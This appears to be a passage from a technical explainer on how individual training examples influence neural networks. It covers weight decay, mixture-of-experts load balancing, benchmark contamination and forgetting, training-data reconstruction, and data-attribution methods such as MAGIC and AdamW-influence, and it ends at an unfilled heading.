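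Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance across the signals within one example. If one example has the three signals 0, 2 and 10, they still become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, but no other example can change those values. Group normalisation does the same within groups of an image's channels. RMS normalisation divides an example's signals by their root mean square without subtracting a mean.

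Most large language models use layer or RMS normalisation, which normalises each position in the text separately and so does not link examples as batch normalisation does.

### What links examples in language models?

Many language-model training runs limit the length of the whole batch gradient. If the length exceeds a limit $C$, the training code multiplies the gradient by $C$ divided by that length. Suppose a model has two weights, example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, so with $C = 1$ it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without B, the gradient (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), so removing B changes the step for the first weight even though B's gradient for that weight is zero.

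A and B still have separate gradients, so someone who recorded the scaling factor could divide the step between them. But removing one example can also change the factor, and so change how much the other contributes. The factor doesn't change if the gradient stays under the limit both with and without the example. DP-SGD avoids this dependence by clipping each example's gradient before adding them.

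Mixture-of-experts models create another link. They contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router sends most tokens to the same experts, the others learn little, so training often adds a load-balancing loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, define it for $E$ experts as

$$E\sum_{k=1}^{E} f_k P_k,$$

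where $f_k$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $k$ and $P_k$ is the average probability it gives that expert. This is a product of batch averages, so it does not split into one independent loss per example.

For example, suppose a batch has two texts with two tokens each, and each token goes to one of two experts. Both tokens from the first text go to expert 1, and the second text's tokens go one to each expert. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss is $0.5 + P_1$, so training pushes the router away from expert 1 for both texts. Without the first text, the fractions are equal and the loss is always 1, so the second text gets no gradient from load balancing.

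Qiu and colleagues studied how many texts to use when computing these fractions. Training systems usually compute them separately for the few sequences on each device, which pushes the router to spread each batch evenly over all experts, even if the batch is all computer code. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the counts across devices and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

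| Model size, in total weights | Sequences sharing the fractions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 |

Experts also specialised more by subject when more sequences shared the fractions. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues computed the fractions from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as one device would hold. The smaller model's perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full count, so the mix of texts mattered much more than the number of tokens.

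The better-performing method links each text to hundreds of others instead of a handful. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) also uses fractions from the whole batch. The load-balancing loss usually has a small weight, such as 0.01 in *OLMoE* (2024), but it can still affect the router enough to change which experts learn from a text. None of these experiments measured the effect of removing a single text.

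Some mixture-of-experts systems also limit how many tokens each expert can process and drop the rest. Removing one text can then let an expert process a token from another text that it would otherwise have dropped. Qiu and colleagues used a routing method that drops no tokens to keep this from affecting their comparisons.

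## Does weight decay wash out an old example?

At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ and adds the new update. The shrinking also applies to whatever earlier updates left in the weights, so an example's own updates fade even if no later example pulls against them. If $a_t$ stands for Adam's averaged gradient after the division, $\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$, one step is

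$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,a_t,$$

and repeating it $T$ times from the initial weights gives

$$w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{T-1-t}\,a_t.$$

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) points out that this makes the weights an exponential moving average, like the ones Adam keeps of its gradients. The average is taken over $-a_t/\lambda$, and each new value enters with weight $\eta\lambda$. The average reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, its timescale.

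*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as the usual default for language models. With $\eta = 0.0003$, the timescale is then about 33,000 steps. An update shrinks to half its original size after 23,000 steps and to about 5% after 100,000. A momentum buffer at the usual $\beta = 0.9$ decays far faster.

Under plain SGD, a later batch multiplies the gap between the real and counterfactual runs by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature. Weight decay also changes this factor, to $1 - \eta(h + \lambda)$, so the gap shrinks even in flat directions but still grows where $h$ is more negative than $-\lambda$.

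In the photograph classifier with 5,000 steps per epoch, a timescale of 33,000 steps would be 6.7 epochs. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a small language model on datasets of different sizes and found that the best timescale in epochs was roughly the same for each size. The best $\lambda$ therefore falls as the dataset grows. If developers follow this rule and train for the same number of epochs, an update from halfway through training keeps about the same fraction of its size whatever the size of the dataset.

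### Changing the learning rate

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go. This has two opposite effects on an old update, because later steps shrink it less but also add smaller updates of their own. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, derive the coefficient for any schedule. In the notation used here, the value $a_i$ enters the final weights multiplied by

$$-\eta_i\prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

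For a run of 100,000 steps with $\lambda = 0.1$, the table compares a constant learning rate of 0.0003 with one that falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero. The entries are the sizes of these coefficients divided by 0.0003.

| Position of the update in the run | Constant learning rate | Linear fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Halfway | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 90% of the way | 0.74 | 0.10 |
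| Last step | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the falling schedule, the first update counts more than twice as much as one 90% of the way through training, and an update about 42% of the way through has the largest coefficient. So an example's age alone doesn't determine how much of its update survives.

This kind of schedule also works well in practice. Bergsma and colleagues trained a language model with 610 million weights on 80 tokens per weight, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per weight with a learning rate that stopped at a tenth of its peak. They attribute this partly to the flatter coefficients, which average out noise over more updates.

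### What the average leaves out

Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the moving-average view ignores how each update depends on the weights before it. The coefficients therefore measure how much of an example's direct effect remains, but they do not limit its indirect effect.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, and every later example has the loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and 1. The model uses plain SGD with $\eta = 0.1$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$. The weight starts at −0.05, and an early example's update adds 0.1, which moves it to 0.05. The later examples then move it to 0.95, slightly short of 1 because of weight decay. Without the early example, they would have moved it to −0.95.

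After 1,000 steps, weight decay has shrunk the original update from 0.1 to 0.000004, but removing the example has an effect of 1.9 because later examples keep the weight in the valley of the loss that the update moved it into.

Later examples can also erase an effect much faster than weight decay, as in the two-step case under plain SGD. Which of these happens in a large network has to be determined by experiment.

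### Do language models forget benchmark questions?

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained language models from scratch on web text. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in the text, repeating different groups of questions between 4 and 144 times, and held out another 10,000 questions. If a model does better on the inserted questions than on the held-out ones, it has retained something from seeing them in training.

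The table shows the accuracy of two models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Researchers call this the Chinchilla amount, after a language model whose developers estimated that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Weights in the model | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
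| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Training on more text weakened the effect. When the smaller model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, questions seen 12 times had an advantage of 18 percentage points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect an advantage.

To see how the advantage fades, they inserted all the questions early in training, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts, then continued with ordinary text. After one more Chinchilla amount, about 2.5 billion tokens for this model, every group of inserted questions still had an advantage. After five, none did, including the questions the model had seen 144 times.

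They also inserted the questions from four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 13% of what remained of the original run, removed 87% of that gain. An advantage of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Weight decay helped cause this forgetting. Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated 124-million-weight model at four weight-decay settings, changing nothing else, and the model forgot faster when weight decay was stronger. At the strongest setting they needed to follow it for only 120 steps, compared with 62,500 at $\lambda = 0.1$. In all four runs, the gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay, the product of the factors $1-\eta_j\lambda$.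 But the model also forgot without weight decay, so later training must remove some of the effect in other ways.

From these results, Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that models forget examples at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay. This would be useful because anyone who knows the learning-rate schedule and $\lambda$ can calculate the decay, even for a model that is too expensive to retrain. For OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training decay to almost nothing by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the same is true of the first 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

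Two of their other results suggest that the decay estimate is not a general limit. In one run, they repeated the same 100 million tokens after the inserted questions, and the gap levelled off above zero. Weight decay continues to shrink old updates in such a run, so if the gap stays there, the decay estimate must eventually fall below it. The hypothesis may therefore hold only when the model keeps receiving new text. In another comparison, the questions spread most evenly through training had the largest advantage, whereas a simple moving average would favour the questions seen last.

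The experiments also don't measure the full effect of removing an example. They compare accuracy on two sets of questions in one model, so they would miss an effect that changed both sets equally. Bordt and colleagues checked for this in one heavily contaminated model, which scored 42.2% on the held-out questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. This rules out a large side effect on accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can still have very different weights. Bordt and colleagues also warn that random strings or other uniquely identifying text, which matter most for privacy, may be forgotten differently from benchmark questions.

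### Which memorised text does weight decay work against?

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of each training step on one piece of text. An AdamW step subtracts several vectors from the weights: a vector $u_z$ for each example $z$ in the batch, a vector $u_{\text{mom}}$ from the old momentum and a vector $u_{\text{decay}} = \eta\lambda w$. If $\Phi$ is the average gradient of the loss on a text $x$ along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, then

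$$\text{change in loss on } x = -\Phi\cdot\Big(\sum_z u_z + u_{\text{mom}} + u_{\text{decay}}\Big).$$

The terms add up exactly, even though the loss is curved, because $\Phi$ accounts for the curvature along the step. Each $u_z$ still uses Adam's shared divisor, and $\Phi$ depends on the whole step, so the term for example $z$ is not the effect of leaving $z$ out.

Eichin and colleagues applied the split to Pythia language models and looked at text that the finished models could continue word for word. They compared memorised passages that appear more than five times in the training data with rarer memorised passages and with passages that the models had not memorised. The alignment between an example's update and $\Phi$ ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the update lowers the loss on the text.

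In Pythia-1B, the often-repeated passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates, compared with about 0.25 for the rarer ones and about 0.18 for passages that were not memorised. Updates from other text worked against the often-repeated passages through most of training, and weight decay also tended to work against them. For the rarer passages, the average alignment with updates from other text stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues suggest that often-repeated passages need the repetition to stay memorised, while the rare ones lie in directions that other updates mostly don't change.

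If so, some rare examples may fade more slowly than benchmark questions. The evidence is limited, though, because each group had only 32 passages and Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates. Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser states, so the simulation leaves out the momentum term and estimates Adam's divisor from other training data. It also inserts each passage at chosen points in training instead of where it really occurred, so the results don't show how long ago the models last saw the rare passages.

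### Weights as a sum of gradients

When training uses each example repeatedly, weight decay can have the opposite result and tie the finished weights to every example. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples plus an L2 penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(w) + \lambda w = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad w = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(w).$$

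The weights equal a sum with exactly one term for each example. The starting weights and the order of the data don't appear in the sum.

For plain SGD, the L2 penalty has the same effect as weight decay, and the weights are a moving average of $-1/\lambda$ times the batch gradients. Once the weights settle, each example's gradient is the same in every epoch, so this average equals the sum above. Old updates still fade, but each epoch replaces them with new ones. Under AdamW, Adam's shared divisor changes the formula, so the sum doesn't apply as it stands.

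Splitting the weights exactly among the training examples still doesn't give the effect of removing each one. Suppose there are two examples, $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, and training minimises the average of their losses $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ with weight decay $\lambda = 1$. The total gradient is $(w-2)+w$, so training ends at $w = 1$. Each example contributes $-\tfrac12(w-x)$ to the negative gradient.

| Example | Term in the sum | Weight after retraining without it | Removal effect |
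|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| $x = 3$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum assigns the whole weight to $x = 3$. Subtracting that term leaves 0, but retraining without $x = 3$ gives 0.5. The gradient of $x = 1$ is zero at the trained weight only because $x = 3$ moved the weight to 1. Without $x = 3$, the weight stays below 1, so $x = 1$ has a nonzero gradient and contributes to the result.

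Removing $x = 1$ has an effect only because the loss is then averaged over one example instead of two, which gives the remaining loss more weight relative to the penalty. If the divisor stayed at 2, removing $x = 1$ would change nothing, and removing $x = 3$ would give 0.33, which still doesn't match the subtracted result of 0.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use this sum to explain predictions. Their representer theorem covers the last layer of a network. Let $f_i$ be the signals that enter this layer for training example $i$, and $f_t$ the signals for a new input. The layer's output for the new input is then

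$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(f_i\cdot f_t),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the slope of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the layer's output. A training example therefore matters to a prediction if the network finds it similar to the new input and its loss still has a steep slope.

The theorem requires an L2 penalty on the last layer and a point where the total gradient is very close to zero. Ordinary training rarely gets close enough, so Yeh and colleagues continued training the last layer with a more precise method. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the sum and the network's outputs was then almost 1.

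The split can help find faults. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, many of the training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes beside another animal and carried the other animal's label. But the method treats the signals $f_i$ as fixed, although the same training examples shaped the earlier layers that produce them. The high correlation confirms that the sum adds up to the right output, but it does not show what would happen without a given image.

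Subtracting one term can come close to retraining if the examples barely interact. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study classifiers trained without weight decay until their weights approach a similar sum of gradients. They assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is close to zero. One gradient ascent step of the right size on an example's loss then cancels its term and hardly changes the network's outputs on the other examples.

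For linear classifiers, Melamed and colleagues prove that the result points in nearly the same direction as the retrained weights. For two-layer networks, they prove only that the result is close to weights that nearly satisfy the conditions a retrained network would approach, and many different sets of weights can satisfy those conditions.

### Recovering training images from the weights

If the weights are a sum of gradients, someone who has only the weights can search for images whose gradients add up to them. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues did this in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), using small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. They started from random images and coefficients, then adjusted both until the sum matched the weights as closely as possible. From a network trained on 500 images in ten classes, they recovered recognisable versions of 101.

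With some weight-decay settings, the method recovered many more images than it did without weight decay. Weight decay also made the method work on networks with standard starting weights and on a convolutional network, where an earlier version had failed. Buzaglo and colleagues explain that without weight decay, the weights approach a sum of gradients only in the limit of very long training. With weight decay, they are close to such a sum as soon as the total gradient is small. Networks trained with weight decay also had more images close to the boundary between classes, and those images are easier to recover.

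Han and colleagues, however, found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting in language models with up to 4 billion weights. The two findings are compatible because Han and colleagues compared the average loss on training text with the loss on new text, while Buzaglo and colleagues looked for individual images in networks trained for many iterations on at most a few thousand images. Buzaglo and colleagues used networks with only a few layers and did not randomly alter the images during training, although developers of larger image classifiers often do.

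Later work has cast doubt on how much the weights alone reveal. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) analyse the original version of the attack, for two-class networks trained without weight decay. They prove that many other datasets satisfy the same condition as the real one. For instance, one can often replace two similar examples with one between them, or split one example into two. If the real examples don't span the whole input space, infinitely many alternatives exist, some arbitrarily far from the real data.

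The one-weight model with the L2 penalty has the same kind of ambiguity, because the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 0 and 4 all lead to $w = 1$. An attacker has to know something else about the data, such as the range of pixel values. When Refael and colleagues gave the attack less of this knowledge, its reconstructions were further from the real images. They also found that longer training made networks harder to attack, although it brings the weights closer to the sum.

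*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) extends the method to classifiers that build on pretrained networks and use weight decay. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the same relation between weights and gradients to test whether a known example was in the training set, which avoids searching for unknown images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks in experiments with 100 training points. But *Data Reconstruction* (2026) describes the theory as incomplete, because nothing guarantees that the true examples are the only solution.

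### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

Weight decay works differently on weights that feed into batch normalisation. Doubling the weights behind one signal doubles that signal for every example, along with its batch mean and standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. The network's output therefore depends on the direction of this weight vector $w$ but not its length.

So weight decay alone can't remove an old update's influence from such a layer. If it shrank all the layer's weights to 5% of their size and training added nothing new, the layer would still compute the same function. An old update loses influence only when newer updates make up a larger share of the weight vector.

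The length does affect how quickly the direction changes. Since lengthening $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is always perpendicular to $w$. And since a longer vector needs a larger step to turn by the same angle, doubling the length halves the gradient. If $G$ is the gradient's length when $w$ has length 1, an SGD step has length $\eta G/\lVert w\rVert$ and turns $w$ by an angle of about

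$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,G.$$

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, calls $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ the effective learning rate. Weight decay keeps $w$ short and this rate high. Without weight decay, the perpendicular steps would keep lengthening $w$, and the effective learning rate would fall towards zero.

The two influences on the length eventually balance. By Pythagoras' theorem, one SGD step with weight decay changes the squared length to

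$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

If the length stays the same from one step to the next, then $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 \approx 2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, leaving out the tiny term in $\eta^2\lambda^2$. The angle per step is about $\eta\lVert g\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, so it comes to

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the direction turns by 0.01 radians per step, or a little over half a degree, however large the gradients are. (Van Laarhoven gives the effective learning rate at this balance as proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the formulas leading up to it give $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.)

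*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) extends the calculation to other optimisers. With a momentum of 0.9, the same settings give 0.007 radians per step. AdamW with $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$ gives about 0.002. The derivation assumes that gradients are mostly noise, but its predictions were accurate for the normalised layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and for a version of the language model GPT-2 with normalised weights. Both networks took some time to reach the balance. Ordinary language models aren't exactly independent of the length of their weights, but Kosson and colleagues found that these weights often turn at close to the predicted rate.

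### How one example changes later step sizes

An example's gradient changes the length of $w$ as well as its direction, and the length affects the effective learning rate for every example that follows. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $\eta = 0.1$. A gradient of length 5 then gives a step of length 0.5, which raises the squared length of $w$ from 1 to 1.25. The effective learning rate falls by 20%, so later examples with the same $G$ turn the weights 20% less than they would have without that step.

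How much a step lengthens the weight vector depends on the square of the batch gradient, so the effects of different examples on the length aren't additive, just as they aren't in Adam's second moment. An example whose gradient opposes the rest of its batch can shorten the step and leave later examples with a higher effective learning rate.

Real changes in length are much smaller. At the balance point with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, a whole batch adds 0.01% to the squared length. Leaving a typical example out of a batch of 256 changes the squared length by less than one part in a million.

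The change in length also fades. Near the balance point, if $G$ stays constant, each step multiplies a small gap in the squared length by about $1 - 4\eta\lambda$. Weight decay accounts for half of this shrinkage. The other half arises because a longer vector has smaller gradients and therefore grows more slowly. The gap fades on a timescale of 5,000 steps, a quarter of the 20,000 over which weight decay shrinks an update. By then the altered step sizes have affected the direction of $w$, and those changes can last longer.

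Unlike momentum, this link between examples requires no extra stored information, because the length is part of the weights. Making $w$ 1% longer reduces the next gradient by about 1%, which the Hessian already accounts for, since $Hw = -g$ for these weights. A calculation that follows small gaps in the weights from step to step therefore includes the change in effective learning rate.

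## How accurately can an example's effect be recovered from a recorded training run?

Momentum, Adam's averages, batch normalisation and weight decay are all ordinary arithmetic. Given the initial weights, the order of the data, every random choice and the optimiser's settings, the finished network is a computable function of its training data. As with plain SGD, rerunning training without an example gives the effect of removing it from that particular run, apart from rounding. This is the strongest objection to calling the problem intractable. Differentiating the function covers every example in one calculation, without a separate rerun for each.

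### Differentiating through a whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example $i$ a multiplier $a_i$ on its loss. At $a_i = 1$ the example counts as usual, and at $a_i = 0$ its gradient disappears from every batch. The state $s_t$ contains everything that training carries from one step to the next, which for Adam means the weights and both moving averages. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the batch's gradients:

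$$s_{t+1} = h_t\Big(s_t,\ \sum_{i\in\text{batch }t} a_i\nabla\ell_i(w_t)\Big).$$

After the last step, they measure something about the finished network, such as its loss on one test photograph. Let $f$ be that measurement as a function of all the multipliers. Removing example $i$ lowers its multiplier by 1, so the predicted result is

$$f_{\text{without } i} \approx f - \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

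The calculation of these derivatives runs backwards through training, starting with the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final state. At each step, it loads the saved state and batch and works out how much each example's multiplier affected the measurement through that step. It then carries the derivative back to the previous state, including the optimiser state. Finally, it adds up each example's amounts over all the steps that used it.

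In the two-step case with $x = 4$ followed by $x = 0$, let the measurement be the final weight, which is 1. In the second step, $x = 0$ had a gradient of 2, so the derivative with respect to its multiplier is $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$. In the first step, $x = 4$ had a gradient of −4, so the derivative for its multiplier is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 1$, where the last factor is the $1 - 0.5$ from going back through the second step. The method therefore predicts a final weight of 0 without $x = 4$ and 2 without $x = 0$, and both are correct. With both examples removed, it predicts 1 instead of the true value of 0, because it sums the individual effects, which are not additive.

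The backward pass needs every intermediate state, and saving them all would take too much storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For $T$ steps and a chosen $k$, it keeps about $k\log_k T$ states and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times in total. For the photograph classifier with 450,000 updates and $k = 10$, that would be about 57 saved states and between six and seven runs.

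Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, computing the effect of every training example on one measurement takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training. Each further measurement takes the same amount again. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the effects on many measurements together.

The method therefore suits questions such as which of 50,000 images led a network to misclassify one photograph. Someone who only wants to know what the network would be like without one image can rerun training once without it, which takes less compute and needs no approximation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a forward version for plain SGD that carries one example's derivative along with the weights. It estimates the change in every weight without storing past states, but it needs a separate calculation for each example.

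### How well do the predictions match retraining?

Ilyas and Engstrom tested ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10; GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text; and Gemma-2B, a Google language model, fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA. They retrained each model with the same seed and data order, leaving out random groups of 1% to 20% of the training examples throughout, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the groups in exactly the right order.

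With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The predicted losses also had the right size, unlike the other methods' predictions. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, reports about 0.98 for the same method on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. Accuracy fell as the removed groups grew, because the prediction is linear and the true function is not.

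The smallest group for ResNet-9 was 500 images. If effects roughly add up within such groups, the images with large effects account for most of the group's effect. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for influential images, but weaker evidence that they are accurate for typical ones.

Batch normalisation adds a further ambiguity, because an image whose loss is multiplied by zero can still contribute to the batch statistics. The predicted effect of removing the image can then closely match the effect measured by retraining, even though both reflect only a partial removal.

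### When an exact derivative gives the wrong answer

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change in an example's multiplier, but removing the example changes the multiplier from 1 to 0. This is why the first-order estimate for the identical examples A and B was about a hundred times too small. Near $a = 1$, the network has learned almost everything it can from both copies, so a slight change in one copy's multiplier has little effect. Each further reduction has a larger effect as the multiplier approaches 0.

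The two-valley model from the previous section is a worse case. If the early example has a multiplier of $a$, the weight after its update is $-0.05 + 0.1a$. The final weight is 0.95 for any multiplier above 0.5 and −0.95 for any below it. At $a = 1$ the derivative of the final weight with respect to $a$ is nearly zero, yet removing the example changes the final weight by 1.9.

Derivatives can also be far too large. If the early update had been 0.05, the weight would have landed exactly on the ridge between the valleys, where each later step multiplies the derivative by 1.09. After 1,000 steps the derivative would be about $10^{37}$, close to the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold.

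Engstrom and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied REPLAY to standard training procedures for real networks. The derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They call a procedure *metasmooth* if its derivatives change little when its inputs change a little. To measure this, they train once on the original data, once on slightly altered data, and once on data altered twice as much in the same direction. The procedure is smooth if the second half of the alteration moves the weights in the same directions as the first half. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1 and depends more on the weights that move most.

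One experiment with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 altered the pixels of 1,000 training images and compared versions of the network. Wider layers, scaled-down outputs and batch normalisation placed before the activation functions all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Batch normalisation can therefore make the whole run easier to differentiate, even though it makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in its batch.

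MAGIC's tests also relied on adjustments. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root in Adam's divisor, because the slope of $\sqrt{v}$ becomes infinite as $v$ approaches zero. They found that training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point is enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the method then can't measure the effects of examples in those first steps.

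*MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to a much harder case, the full training run of a model with 86 million weights, and the derivatives overflowed. Limiting their size during the backward pass avoided the overflow, but the correlation with retraining was then only 0.17 to 0.22. For a model with 152 million weights, the paper differentiated through four stretches of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint, and the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. Together with the fine-tuning results, this is strong evidence that differentiation works over short stretches of language-model training, but it gives no support for using the method over a full pretraining run.

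### Estimating one example's effect under AdamW

Deng and colleagues tested single examples, where Ilyas and Engstrom had removed groups, and used estimates that need less computation than MAGIC's. They sort the errors into three classes. *Config-level* errors arise when the formula doesn't match how training worked, for instance by assuming a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as the straight-line prediction. *System-level* errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't perform operations in the same order every time, and they also affect retraining.

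A good log is enough to get the batches and learning rates right. The optimiser is harder to account for. Earlier methods used the product formula for plain SGD even when AdamW had trained the model. That formula assumes that an example moves the weights once, in proportion to its gradient. It leaves out the delayed and nonlinear effects of Adam's moving averages, so shifting the weights after the step is not equivalent to removing the example from the batch.

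Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, changes the gradient instead. It follows the gaps in the weights and both moving averages, using the three-row rule from the section on Adam. A backward pass builds a matrix that converts a gap at any step into a change in the final weights. This gives an estimate for every example that can be used with any measurement. For $p$ weights the matrix has $p$ rows and $3p$ columns, which is far too large for a language model, so the method follows only a random selection of the weights. Deng and colleagues averaged over ten such selections for the language models. The method also approximates each Hessian from the gradients of the examples in the batch.

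To test it, they left an example out of one step, repeated the rest of training unchanged, and measured the change in loss on validation examples. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and real effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
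| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the formula to the optimiser clearly matters. When the convolutional network was trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the results reversed, with the SGD formula scoring 0.81 and AdamW-influence scoring 0.04.

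Each test removes an example from one step only. The MNIST and Llama runs lasted one epoch, so this removes the example from training entirely. The GPT-2 runs lasted three epochs, and the comparison run still used the example in the other two epochs. The good GPT-2 results therefore don't show how well the method predicts complete removal.

The high correlations also come from training that changed the weights very little. The MNIST runs had 78 steps, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step at most, so a rate of 0.00001 could change each weight by only about 0.0008 over the whole run. At a rate of 0.001, which is common for Adam, the estimates for the convolutional network were almost useless.

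Deng and colleagues explain why larger learning rates and longer runs reduce accuracy. The straight-line rule leaves a small error at each step, which grows with the learning rate and with the square of the gap between the two runs. Later steps carry these errors forward and add new ones. The GPT-2 results show the combined effect. Doubling the number of training blocks, with block length unchanged, extended the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. For the MNIST networks, the estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when few steps remained after the removal.

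One exception to the pattern is the convolutional network trained with SGD, where the correlation was lower at a learning rate of 0.0001 than at 0.001. The random selection of weights may be one reason, since it adds errors unrelated to the learning rate. Deng and colleagues say the straight-line approximation causes nearly all the error that remains once the optimiser is matched, but they measured the whole gap between the estimated and real changes in the weights, which also includes errors from the approximate Hessian. They did not test MAGIC, whose derivatives use neither random weight selection nor an approximate Hessian.

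They could predict where the estimates would be bad by using a formula for the accumulated error, which needs no retraining. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real error across the examples. To check the formula, they computed the real effect of all 4,992 training examples by retraining, in each of four set-ups. Retraining for every example was therefore feasible for a small network and a short run, even for the effects that they call intractable.

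### Is one example's effect larger than the noise?

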